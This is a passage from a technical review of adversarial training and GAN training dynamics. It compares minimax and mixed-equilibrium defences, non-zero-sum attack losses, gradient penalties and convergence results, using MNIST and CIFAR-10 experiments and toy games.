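| Trained against | MNIST: FGSM | MNIST: attack network | CIFAR-10: FGSM | CIFAR-10: attack network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
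| Nothing | 98.3 | 100.0 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| FGSM, minimax | 14.4 | 100.0 | 48.1 | 34.3 |
| Attack network, minimax | 11.6 | 1.8 | 73.1 | 23.9 |
| Attack network, alternating | 15.8 | 3.2 | 72.1 | 23.8 |

On MNIST, training against the network also protected the classifier from FGSM. On CIFAR-10 it gave almost no protection, with FGSM causing 73.1% errors compared with 76.6% without any defence. Similarly, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against Jiang and colleagues' image-only attacker had no defence against PGD. A minimax solution guarantees protection only against the attacks included in the inner maximum.

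The minimax correction itself mattered most on MNIST at the largest budget, 0.4, where it cut the error rate under the attack network from 89.7% to 36.4%. It made little difference on CIFAR-10. The tables for that dataset show mixed results, although Hamm and Mehra say that their minimax method outperformed the alternatives there too. At a budget of 0.08, a new FGSM attack caused an error rate of 46.2% on the minimax classifier and 33.8% on a classifier retrained for 40 rounds. Under the attack network, the minimax classifier did better, with an error rate of 60.7% against 79.7%. Hamm and Mehra propose minimising the loss under the strongest of several attack types, but left this to future work because of the computation required.

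### Pure and mixed equilibria

The theory assumes an attacker who can choose any perturbation within the budget, instead of one who uses FGSM or an attack network. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that this game has no pure equilibrium if the attacker incurs a small penalty for attacking. Their proof covers binary classification with any classifier that has a continuous score. The penalty applies either to each point the attacker moves or to the distance it moves them.

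When the attacker is penalized for each point it moves, the best attack moves only points close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. This attack moves every positive example out of the strip just inside the positive side, so the defender should now label that strip negative. That moves the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one, and the cycle starts again.

This result depends on the attacker paying a penalty for its attacks. Pinot and colleagues show that without one, the game can have a trivial equilibrium. If the classes are two overlapping bell curves, the attacker moves every point as far as it is allowed towards the boundary, and the best boundary stays where it was. PGD training also attacks every image without a penalty, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it.

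Under the same assumptions, Pinot and colleagues proved that for any single classifier, some random mixture of two classifiers has a lower worst-case loss. The mixture combines the original classifier with the best classifier against the best attack on the original. It has a lower loss because an attack that fools one of the two tends to fail on the other. The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't randomise.

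*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) lets both sides randomise and illustrates the game with points on a line. Half of the data have label $-1$ and lie at 0. The other half have label $+1$ and are split equally between $-1$ and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. Of the two classifiers in the example, one predicts $+1$ only below $-½$ and the other only above ½.

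Under attack, either classifier gets every point wrong. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between them, the attacker has to guess whether to move the points at 0 left or right, and succeeds half the time, so the error falls to ¾. If the attacker also tosses a coin for each of these points, neither side can gain by changing its odds. The example depends on the defender having only these two options, since a classifier that always answers $-1$ would be wrong only half the time.

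Their general theorem states that the minimax and maximin values are equal when the classifier can be any probability distribution over a set of classifiers and the attacker can move each point at random within the budget. The loss must be bounded and satisfy a mild continuity condition, and the error count meets both requirements for ordinary networks. The theorem guarantees approximate equilibria to any desired precision. An exact equilibrium exists if the set of classifiers is finite, or under further conditions on the loss and the set of weights.

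This assumes that the attacker must commit to an image before the defender draws a classifier. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly gets a new draw each time and needs only one of the drawn classifiers to fail.

In practice, the gains from mixing have been much less certain than the theorems. Pinot and colleagues mixed a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 classifier with a second one trained on adversarial examples against the first. Under a 100-step PGD attack on the mixture's average loss, accuracy rose from 42% to 55%, while clean accuracy fell from 83% to 80%. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) then showed that this attack was badly suited to mixtures. Under the paper's own attack, such mixtures did worse than a single adversarially trained classifier.

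An attack that follows the average gradient can fail to fool either classifier. Suppose that moving an input 0.8 to the right fools one classifier and moving it 0.8 upwards fools the other, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1. The average gradient points diagonally, so the attack moves the input only 0.71 in each direction and fools neither. Dbouk and Shanbhag instead attack the classifiers one after another and keep a change if the mixture's accuracy doesn't rise. Their result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns exact best replies and the second classifier in the experiment was an ordinary trained network.

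Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks and report a gain of just over one percentage point over plain adversarial training. A mixture of two took about four times as long to train, and a mixture of four took twelve times as long. This small gain is weak evidence because they kept the better of two runs for each setting and tested before Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack existed.

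Later work studies narrower versions of the problem. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) restricts both sides to a list of known attacks and defences, which gives a finite game that linear programming can solve. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives conditions under which a mixture can help. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows how to remove the randomness from a classifier that adds noise to its input, by fixing several random draws in advance and taking a majority vote. This would not help in matching pennies, because an opponent who knows the fixed draws can predict the result of the vote.

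### GANs without an equilibrium

The original GAN proof and Triple-GAN's theorem both establish an equilibrium by assuming that the generator can match the data exactly. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) examines the case where it can't. In the main example, the data follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation above 1. The generator is linear and receives standard normal noise, but a limit on its weights keeps the standard deviation of its output from exceeding 1.

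Suppose the data are one-dimensional, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generator's closest match is a normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1. The best discriminator against that generator outputs 0.33 at 0 and 0.94 at 3, because values far from 0 are much more common in the real data. If the discriminator stays fixed, the generator gains by shifting all its output to one side, even though this matches the data less well. The discriminator then has to change too, and no pair of choices is stable.

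The theorem covers the original GAN loss with an unrestricted discriminator, as well as some Wasserstein GANs, which use a different distance between distributions. It doesn't apply to every generator that can't match the data distribution. Farnia and Ozdaglar show that the Wasserstein versions do have an equilibrium when the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce.

They also tested real GANs. After 200,000 generator updates on MNIST or photographs of faces, they froze the discriminator and kept training the generator. At an equilibrium, the generator could not have lowered its loss. But the loss fell quickly and the pictures got much worse for all three types of GAN on both datasets, so these GANs had made good pictures without reaching an equilibrium.

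Farnia and Ozdaglar suggest that a GAN is better seen as a leader–follower game in which the generator moves first. Their "proximal equilibrium" lets the discriminator readjust after the generator moves, but penalizes large changes. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) explains that the solution ranges from the leader–follower solution, when there is no penalty, to a Nash equilibrium, when the penalty is large enough to prevent any readjustment.

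Matyasko and Chau's defence is similar in that its fixed attack can't learn to match the data, but Farnia and Ozdaglar's theorem doesn't prove that the defence has no equilibrium.

### An equilibrium that training can miss

Even if a good equilibrium exists, taking turns may not lead to it. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a linear classifier with two classes. The proof assumes that the features are independent given the label, and that each averages $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. The loss is the hinge loss, which is zero for examples classified correctly by a wide enough margin, plus a penalty on large weights.

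A feature is non-robust if its average is no larger than the attacker's budget. For example, a feature might average 0.01 for the positive class when the budget is 0.02. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts the average to $-0.01$. A classifier retrained on the attacked data gives it a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the original average up to 0.03, and the next classifier makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights never settle if there are enough non-robust features, the budget is more than twice their averages and the penalty on weights is strong enough.

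The game nevertheless has a pure equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same classifier, which ignores all non-robust features. In their construction, the attacker shifts the feature by 0.01, although it could shift it by up to 0.02. The 0.01 shift makes the feature's average zero for both classes, so the classifier can learn nothing from it. A larger shift would do no more damage, because the classifier ignores the feature.

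This doesn't conflict with Pinot and colleagues' theorem, because Balcan and colleagues use linear classifiers and a different loss, and their attacker is not penalized for attacks that fail to change a prediction.

For a linear classifier, a defender can reach the equilibrium by putting the formula for the worst attack into the loss, as with the four-input classifier earlier. Each unit of weight on the feature then adds 0.01 to the margin, but the attack subtracts 0.02, so the best weight is zero. In a simulation with 2,000 features, only one of them robust, alternating training gave 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Training with the formula gave 70% for both, the same as the accuracy of the robust feature alone.

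Deep networks have no such formula, but another of their results bears on PGD training, which normally takes one classifier step per attack. On a task separating handwritten 0s from 1s, alternating training did about as well as the formula when the classifier took one gradient step per attack. Its robust accuracy dropped by about ten points with two steps and by almost twenty with three. Fully retraining the classifier against each attack is the extreme case, which may explain why Hamm and Mehra's first rounds swung so widely.

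### Should both sides use the same loss?

The discussion so far has mostly treated the attacker's gain as the classifier's loss. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) argues that this fails once training replaces the error count with cross-entropy, the usual training loss. The error on an image is either 0 or 1, so it has no useful gradient. Cross-entropy does, and with suitable scaling it is never smaller than the error. A defender can safely minimise this upper bound, because lowering it far enough also lowers the error, but an attacker can raise it without causing any error.

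Their example is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a classifier has ten classes and the attacker can choose between two perturbations:

| | Correct class | Strongest wrong class | Cross-entropy | Fooled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | No |
| Perturbation B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | Yes |

An attacker maximising cross-entropy picks A, which leaves the classifier unsure but correct. This can't happen with two classes, because cross-entropy then rises exactly when the true class's score falls relative to the other class's.

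Robey and colleagues therefore change the attacker's goal to maximising the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. Their attack, BETA, runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the best result. If the searches are exact, BETA finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. The classifier still minimises cross-entropy on the attacked image, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

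They compared this with ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table gives the accuracy in per cent of the best and last versions of each network, to show any robust overfitting, which is a loss of robust accuracy late in training. APGD is a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Trained against | Clean, best | PGD, 40 steps: best | PGD, 40 steps: last | APGD: best | APGD: last |
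|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 | 45.91 | 39.45 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 | 45.22 | 45.00 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 | 49.20 | 48.70 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

With ten steps each, the best BETA-trained and PGD-trained networks are about equally robust. BETA's advantage is that its last network is nearly as good as its best. The size of that advantage is uncertain because the last PGD-trained network did better under APGD than under plain PGD, although APGD should be the stronger attack. BETA also needs nine searches per image on CIFAR-10, compared with one for PGD.

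Robey and colleagues blame robust overfitting on the loss that the attacker and classifier share. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) instead attributes it to the classifier memorising non-robust features after the learning rate drops. Changing the attacker's loss can prevent robust overfitting, but so can training on images generated by a diffusion model.

When used to test trained classifiers, BETA came within 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack on nine leading models in 30 steps, far fewer than AutoAttack uses. An existing targeted version of APGD, run for the same number of steps, was at least as strong on all nine. These results support attacking the gaps between class scores, but evaluators had already been doing something similar.

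Several designs described earlier also use separate losses, but not all of them answer this objection. Lee and colleagues' generator minimises the probability of the correct class, so it too would select perturbation A. Matyasko and Chau's attack comes closer to what Robey and colleagues want because it targets a particular wrong class. If it raises that class's probability above ½, the classifier is certainly wrong. Vandenhende and colleagues' generator is also trained for realism, but its measure of difficulty is still the classifier's own loss.

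Jiang and colleagues had already written adversarial training as a leader–follower problem in which the two sides may have different objectives. In one of their examples, adversarial interpolation training, the attack changes an image's internal features relative to those of another image, and the classifier trains on a slightly altered label.

Robey repeats the objection in his thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). Other recent work has adopted the leader–follower form more readily than the separate losses. *Perturbed Gradient Descent via Convex Quadratic Approximation for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* (2025) allows different losses and notes that the problem reduces to standard minimax when the losses are equal and opposite. *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2025) reports that leader–follower methods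 generally did better than standard adversarial training and TRADES on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

*Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (November 2026) still used cross-entropy for both the classifier and the attacker. It runs PGD on slightly different versions of the classifier and measures how the perturbations change, so that each update can account for the attacker's response. Hamm and Mehra's gradient penalty had the same purpose.

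## Why is training unstable, and what steadies it?

Gradient training can fail to reach an equilibrium even in a game with one weight per player. Suppose the classifier controls $u$, the attacker controls $v$, and the loss is $f(u,v)=uv$. The classifier lowers the loss and the attacker raises it. The only saddle point is $u=v=0$.

Each player's gradient is the other player's weight. If both update at once with step size $h$, the new weights are

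$$\begin{pmatrix}u'\\v'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-h\\h&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\end{pmatrix}$$

Squaring and adding the two rows gives $u'^2+v'^2=(1+h^2)(u^2+v^2)$, so every step moves the pair further from the solution. With $h=0.1$, the distance grows by a factor of 1.005 per step and 1.64 in 100 steps. While $u$ is positive, the attacker raises $v$, and a positive $v$ then drives $u$ down past zero. The same process then repeats with the signs reversed. With a smaller step, the pair still spirals outward, but more slowly.

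If the players take turns, the attacker reacts to the classifier's new weight, so the second row of the matrix becomes $(h,\;1-h^2)$ and the determinant becomes exactly 1. Because this matrix rotates the pair, the long-run growth per step is the square root of the determinant, which is also 1. The pair therefore circles the solution on a slightly flattened ellipse, without spiralling in or out.

Now add a penalty $\tfrac g2\|\partial f/\partial v\|^2$ to the classifier's loss. Here $\partial f/\partial v=u$, so the penalty is $\tfrac g2u^2$ and the simultaneous update becomes

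$$\begin{pmatrix}u'\\v'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1-hg&-h\\h&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant is $1-hg+h^2$. With $h=0.1$ and $g=1$, it is 0.91, and each step multiplies the distance by about 0.954. After 100 steps, the distance is roughly a hundredth of its starting value.

| Penalty weight $g$ | Long-run factor per step, $h=0.1$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.005 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 |
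| 1 | 0.954 |
| 2 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0.990 |

The penalty helps only when its weight exceeds the step size. Above $g=2$ the rotation disappears, but $u$ then moves so slowly that $v$ takes a long time to settle.

### A penalty that looks one step ahead

The same penalty follows from asking the classifier to anticipate the attacker's next move. If the attacker is about to take a gradient step of size $\sigma$, the classifier should care about the loss after that step, which is approximately

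$$f\big(u,\,v+\sigma\nabla_v f(u,v)\big)\approx f(u,v)+\sigma\,\|\nabla_v f(u,v)\|^2$$

The extra term is large when the attacker has a steep slope to climb, so the classifier learns to leave it on flat ground.

Hamm and Mehra derive this penalty with half the weight, $\sigma/2$. They differentiate the loss through the attacker's response, which adds the gradient of $\tfrac\sigma2\|\nabla_v f\|^2$. The other half comes from measuring the classifier's ordinary gradient at the attacker's new position. In the $uv$ game, letting the attacker move first adds exactly that half. The classifier's update is then $u'=u-h(v+hu)$, the same as a simultaneous update with $g=h$, which is why taking turns stops the outward spiral but doesn't make the players converge. The factor of two matters little in practice, since the user chooses the weight.

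Wang and Yu add the penalty for a similar reason. If the generator's gradient becomes large after a classifier update, the generator can easily push the loss back up, and training zigzags. They point out that the penalty is zero at a saddle point, so it doesn't change the solutions. Weight decay would damp the $uv$ game in the same way, but in a real network it also pulls the weights away from the values they would reach under the loss alone.

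Computing the penalty's gradient exactly means differentiating a gradient. Wang and Yu found it faster to compare two ordinary gradients. With $a=\nabla_v f(u,v)$ and a small number $s$,

$$\nabla_u\Big(\tfrac g2\|\nabla_v f\|^2\Big)\approx\frac gs\Big[\nabla_u f(u,\,v+sa)-\nabla_u f(u,v)\Big]$$

The procedure moves the generator a small distance along its own gradient, measures how the classifier's gradient changes, and scales up the difference. In the $uv$ game, the classifier's gradient is $v$ before the move and $v+su$ after it, and the formula gives $gu$, which is exact.

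Wang and Yu set $s$ to a tenth of the generator's learning rate, because a much smaller value can cause numerical errors. On MNIST and SVHN the learning rate is 0.01, so $s=0.001$, and with their penalty weight of 0.01 the multiplier $g/s$ is 10. The classifier's update therefore uses its current gradient plus ten times the change in that gradient over a tenth of a generator step. Ignoring momentum, this sum is a linear estimate of the gradient the classifier would get after one full generator step.

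*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) had already used this kind of lookahead in ordinary GANs. The generator minimises the loss that would result after the discriminator had taken several more steps, and its gradient accounts for how those steps depend on the generator. The tutorial *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) explains that this differs from training the discriminator for longer, because the discriminator doesn't keep the extra steps. In the $uv$ game, looking $k$ steps ahead turns the classifier's loss into $uv+k\sigma u^2$. With $\sigma=0.1$, five steps amount to a penalty of $g=1$. Each additional step takes more computation, though one step is enough for some networks.

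Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, replaced the unrolling with a penalty on the generator's loss, proportional to the squared gradient with respect to the discriminator's weights. The penalty is the same as Hamm and Mehra's, with the generator in place of the classifier as the minimising player. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that, under certain conditions, training with this penalty converges to an equilibrium if it starts close enough to one. On a toy dataset of eight clusters, their GAN quickly spread its output over all eight, while a GAN with ten unrolled steps covered only a few at first.

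The evidence for the penalty in robust classification is thinner. Wang and Yu say that penalising the classifier was enough to stabilise training, but they report no run without the penalty. Hamm and Mehra do make the comparison. For MNIST classifiers trained against FGSM, these are the highest error rates over the sets of FGSM examples they tried, in per cent, with pixels from $-1$ to 1:

| Budget | Without penalty | With penalty |
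|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 15.7 | 8.5 |
| 0.3 | 13.0 | 14.4 |
| 0.4 | 35.5 | 22.1 |

The penalty helps at three of the four budgets, but these figures measure the finished classifiers, not how steadily they trained. The gains could also come from a smoother classifier. When the attack is FGSM rather than a network, the penalty applies to the slope of the loss at each attacked image. The worst perturbation usually lies at the edge of the budget, where the loss is still rising, so the penalty is not zero at the solution and smooths the classifier whether or not it steadies the game. In addition, Hamm and Mehra derive the penalty for an attack that follows the raw gradient, but their experiments use only the gradient's sign.

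The comparison with an attack network is closer to the theory, because there the penalty applies to the attacker's weights. The penalty made almost no difference on MNIST at small budgets, but a large difference at a budget of 0.4. It made little difference on CIFAR-10.

### Which GAN training methods converge?

The $uv$ game isolates a problem that also occurs in real GANs. *The Numerics of GANs* (Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger, 2017) in effect describes training near an equilibrium as a pull towards the solution and a rotation around it. These are the real and imaginary parts of the eigenvalues of the matrix that describes how the players' gradients change near the equilibrium. Simultaneous updates fail at any step size when there is no pull, as in the $uv$ game, and work only with tiny steps when the pull is weak. If the rotation is ten times as strong as the pull, the largest safe step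 is about a hundred times smaller than it would be with the same pull and no rotation.

Their remedy, consensus optimisation, penalises both players for the size of both gradients. In the $uv$ game with a penalty weight of 1, this multiplies the distance by 0.906 at each step, compared with 0.954 when only the classifier is penalised. On a ring of eight clusters, simultaneous updates jumped from cluster to cluster, while consensus optimisation settled smoothly. Wang and Yu cite this paper as the source of their regulariser, but they penalise only one player, so their method is closer to Nagarajan and Kolter's.

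*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) compares the common training methods on an example nearly as simple as $uv$. All the real data sit at 0, the generator puts all its output at a single point, and the discriminator's score is a straight line through 0. When the generator's point reaches 0, the discriminator gets no gradient to flatten its slope, so the slope pushes the point past 0.

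The table summarises their findings on whether training converges when it starts near the equilibrium. The last column is the realistic case for images.

| Method | Data spread over the whole space | Data on a thin surface |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | Yes | Not always |
| Wasserstein GAN | Not always | Not always |
| Wasserstein GAN with a penalty pulling slopes towards 1 | Not always | Not always |
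| Noise added to real and generated data | Yes | Yes |
| Consensus optimisation | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty pulling slopes towards 0 | Yes | Yes |

The slope that the penalty targets matters because the discriminator is flat at equilibrium, so pulling its slope towards 1 keeps it from settling there. Mescheder and colleagues showed that pulling the slope towards 0 on either real or generated data alone is enough for local convergence. On ImageNet and large photographs of faces, GANs trained without the penalty soon produced very similar images, while applying it to real data kept training stable.

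A two-time-scale update, which gives the players different learning rates, did not help on the small example. The $uv$ game suggests a reason, since with learning rates $a$ and $b$ the determinant for simultaneous updates is $1+ab$, which exceeds 1 for any pair of rates. Jiang and colleagues used two time scales with their gradient attacker, updating it with Adam at a rate of 0.001 and the classifier by gradient descent with momentum at an initial rate of 0.1. They don't report results without it.

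None of these theorems covers a classifier trained against a perturbation generator. Their main results assume that the generator can match the data exactly and that the discriminator is then flat, but a classifier can never be flat everywhere because it must keep distinguishing its classes. The results apply more directly to a critic, which does the same job as a GAN's discriminator, and Matyasko and Chau's critic already has a gradient penalty. Even with a critic, the first assumption may fail, because a fixed attack may be unable to match the real images.

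### Failures that experiments have shown

A GAN's discriminator can become so good that the generator has little to learn from. In robust training, the classifier can overpower the generator in the same way. Wang and Yu found that simultaneous updates could lead to what looked like saddle points, where the generator seemed unable to improve. Running more gradient steps on the generator alone then made it stronger, so training had stalled before reaching a true saddle point.

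They therefore gave the generator five gradient steps for every classifier step, all on the same batch of images. Reusing the batch lets the generator find damaging perturbations for those images before the classifier trains on them. On MNIST they repeated the whole procedure five times, for 25 generator steps per classifier step, and report that this improved robustness. They give no accuracies for other schedules, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

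Extra attacker steps strengthen a weak attacker but don't stop the game from circling. In the $uv$ game, five attacker steps in a row are the same as one step five times as long, and alternating updates still circle. This may be why Wang and Yu used both the extra steps and the penalty.

Jiang and colleagues saw a different kind of instability in their image-only and slim attackers. They suspected that the slim attacker lost information by shrinking the image inside the network. Passing the original image and gradient directly to its last layer stabilised it without any change to the update rule, but the resulting classifier was still less robust than one trained with the full-size attacker.

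Catastrophic overfitting occurs in adversarial training with a one-step attack such as FGSM. Training appears to go well, then accuracy under PGD quickly drops to almost zero while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high. The classifier has learned to resist only that particular attack. This is not a failure of two learners to reach an equilibrium, because the attack has no weights to train.

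For example, suppose that in a two-class problem, the loss on one image along the direction FGSM picks is $0.1+3t(1-t)$, where $t$ is the share of the budget used.

| Share of budget used | Loss | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The loss is rising at the clean image, so FGSM steps straight to the end of the budget, where the loss is back to 0.10. Training on that point does little to change the classifier. PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget stops at the halfway point, where the classifier makes an error. Under FGSM training, the classifier can therefore reach a low loss by curving its loss surface instead of flattening it.

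Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM-trained networks had no robustness to PGD at large budgets, which points to the same weakness. Jiang and colleagues mention a related problem called label leaking, in which FGSM uses the correct label to build the perturbation and the classifier learns to infer the label from it. Their transfer tests on CIFAR-10 fit that account, since an FGSM-trained classifier had apparently learned to recognise the perturbations that its own kind of training produces. It classified 89.90% of images correctly when the FGSM examples came from another FGSM-trained network, but only 64.28% when they came from a PGD-trained one.

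A learned attacker that acts in one step could fail in the same way, and Lee and colleagues never tested the classifier they trained with theirs against an iterated attack. Failure isn't inevitable, though, since Jiang and colleagues' gradient attacker also uses the gradient only once, and the classifier trained against it kept 47.72% accuracy under 100-step PGD. One possible reason is that the attacker can change how far it moves each pixel, so a classifier that distorts its loss surface to resist one step size may still be vulnerable to others.

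### Failures argued by analogy

Jiang and colleagues argue that weak attacks can trap training in a cycle. If the attack is far from the worst one, the classifier's gradient on the attacked image may point away from the direction that helps against the worst attack. They illustrate this with the $uv$ game, starting from $(1,0)$ with a step of 0.0001. They describe the path as a circle that never reaches the solution, though it actually spirals outwards by about 0.03% per turn.

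This example doesn't quite support their argument. In the $uv$ game the attacker has no strongest reply, because a larger $v$ always increases the loss when $u$ is positive. If a budget keeps $v$ between $-1$ and 1, the strongest reply is $v=1$ when $u$ is positive and $v=-1$ when it is negative, so the classifier's loss is $|u|$. With $h=0.1$, $u$ falls from 1 to 0 in ten steps and then stays within one step of the solution. In this version, wide cycles occur only if the attacker lags behind the classifier. That is a reason to expect steadier training from PGD, which starts a new search for every batch, than from a generator whose weights still suit an earlier classifier.

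The closest evidence for such a cycle in a classifier comes from other work, as Jiang and colleagues did not demonstrate one. Balcan and colleagues proved that a linear classifier can oscillate forever even against an optimal attacker, so weak attacks are not the only cause. Hamm and Mehra's MNIST classifiers regained an old weakness after fixing a new one, though they were fully retrained between attacks.

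Mode collapse is the GAN failure in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image. An attacker could fail similarly by producing only one kind of perturbation, leaving the classifier unprepared for the rest. There is some reason to expect this, because the attacker's reward is the classifier's loss, which does not favour variety. A GAN's discriminator can penalise a generator for leaving out part of the data because the real data show what is missing, but an attacker has no such target. Jang, Zhao and colleagues added an explicit reward for varied perturbations, which suggests they considered collapse a real danger but does not show how often it happens.

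The closest evidence on generator collapse is indirect. Wang and Yu trained classifiers against four generators, and the one that took only the label as input, and so had just ten possible perturbations, led to the highest accuracy under white-box PGD. Perhaps the perturbations from the generators that took the image as input didn't vary much. Wang and Yu suggest instead that the last parts of the four networks were very similar and led training to similar solutions. Counting the distinct perturbations each generator made would help to decide between these explanations, but they didn't report that. The success of a new generator against a frozen classifier doesn't settle the question either, because training against a generator that was too weak would leave the same gap as training against one that had collapsed.

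### What does a third player add?

*Three-Player Game Training Dynamics* studies the question with games almost as simple as $uv$. It represents both Triple-GAN and Vandenhende and colleagues' method as a game in which a central player $\theta$ opposes two others, $\phi$ and $\psi$, that don't interact directly. The central player is the discriminator in Triple-GAN and the generator in the other method. In the version that the paper simulates, the central player maximises $\theta\phi+\theta\psi$, up to a term in $\theta$ alone, and the others minimise it.

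With equal step sizes, no momentum and no extra term, this game reduces to a two-player game. The two outer players receive the same gradient, so the difference between them never changes, and only their sum $s=\phi+\psi$ matters. Simultaneous updates give $\theta'=\theta+hs$ and $s'=s-2h\theta$, with determinant $1+2h^2$. The third player strengthens the rotation around the solution but adds no pull toward it, so at $h=0.1$ the distance from the solution grows by about 1.0% per step, roughly twice the rate with two players.

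In the paper's simulations, this game reached equilibrium only when the players took turns and used negative momentum. Ordinary momentum adds a fraction of the previous move to the next one, which pushes players who are circling the equilibrium further around it. Negative momentum subtracts that fraction, which slows the circling.

The model assumes that the classifier and generator don't interact directly, so it leaves out Triple-GAN's additional loss for training the classifier on generated images. That loss accounted for most of the method's gain.

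The paper's other game connects all three players through the product $\theta\phi\psi$, which $\theta$ maximises and the others minimise. When the players had equal momentum, training did not bring all three weights to zero. Usually two went to zero and the third settled at a nonzero value. With simultaneous updates the third weight was the maximiser's, and with alternating updates it depended on the order of moves.

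A short calculation helps explain the simultaneous result. Without momentum and with very small steps, $\theta^2+\phi^2$ stays constant, because any increase in one square equals the decrease in the other. The three weights therefore cannot all reach zero unless they start there. If the two minimisers start equal, they eventually shrink to zero together, leaving $\theta$ stuck at a nonzero value.

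These resting points are Nash equilibria by the usual definition, although the paper describes them as falling short of the Nash equilibrium. Once two of the weights are zero, the product stays zero whatever any single player does, so no player gains by changing its weight alone. The game has a whole line of equilibria along each axis, and it is harder to predict which one training will find. Something similar could happen in a real three-player game if two networks stopped giving the third a useful gradient, though the paper doesn't test this.

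It also tries an update order that needs at least three players, in which the maximiser moves first and the two minimisers then move together. In a search over 20 momentum values for each player and three update orders, 24,000 games in all, this order came close to the all-zero point for more momentum combinations than the other two orders did. Negative momentum for the maximiser was especially helpful. These results come from simulations and have not been proved.

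SquidGAN applies the fully connected design to neural networks. The discriminator receives generated images with the labels that the classifier gives them, and the classifier is rewarded when the discriminator accepts those pairs. The only test used points from six normal distributions, one per class, with no images and no adversarial attacks. After 180,000 steps, SquidGAN's clusters were much tighter than Triple-GAN's, but the paper does not claim that SquidGAN is better. Tighter clusters can be a fault, since a good generator should reproduce the spread of each class.

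### Newer ways to stabilise a GAN

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues argue in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) that GANs need not be hard to train, and they introduce a simplified model called R3GAN. Its discriminator scores each generated image relative to a real one, which discourages mode collapse. In an ordinary GAN, the generator can succeed by moving all its images just past a single boundary between real and fake, and the pairing prevents this.

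Training with this loss alone doesn't always converge, so R3GAN adds the penalties that pull the discriminator's slope towards 0. Huang and colleagues proved that a penalty on either real or generated images gives local convergence. They also trained small networks on images made of three stacked MNIST digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations.

| Loss | Images with a slope penalty | Combinations produced |
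|---|---|---|
| Paired | Real and generated | 1,000 |
| Ordinary | Real and generated | 693 |
| Paired | Real only | Training diverged |
| Ordinary | Real only | Training diverged |

The third row shows that a local convergence proof doesn't guarantee stable training. The theorem covers that method only near the equilibrium, and training starts far from it. The discriminator's slope on generated images exploded early on, and changing the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 100 didn't prevent it.

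Because its training is stable, R3GAN could drop most of the special techniques that earlier GANs relied on. It uses no momentum and no normalisation layers, because either can make GAN training fail. On CIFAR-10 it scored 1.96 on FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real images, compared with 2.42 for a version of StyleGAN2, an earlier leading GAN. The attack generators described above used some of the techniques R3GAN avoids. Jiang and colleagues' attacker uses batch normalisation and momentum, and Wang and Yu's MNIST generator also uses momentum.

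R3GAN's tests cover only image generation. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) uses R3GAN's loss and both penalties for a baseline in reinforcement learning, reducing the penalty weight from 0.05 to 0.005 during training. Neither paper tests a classifier under attack. The most direct test for robust classification would apply slope penalties on both natural and attacked images in a critic-based defence.

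## Do the defences survive stronger attacks?

Stable training does not guarantee a robust classifier. Without a mathematical proof, the only way to test robustness is to attack the classifier. An adversarial example proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack may only mean that the attack was poor. Accuracy under any one attack is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Most of the figures so far come from the researchers who proposed each method and also chose the attacks.

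### How an attack can fail

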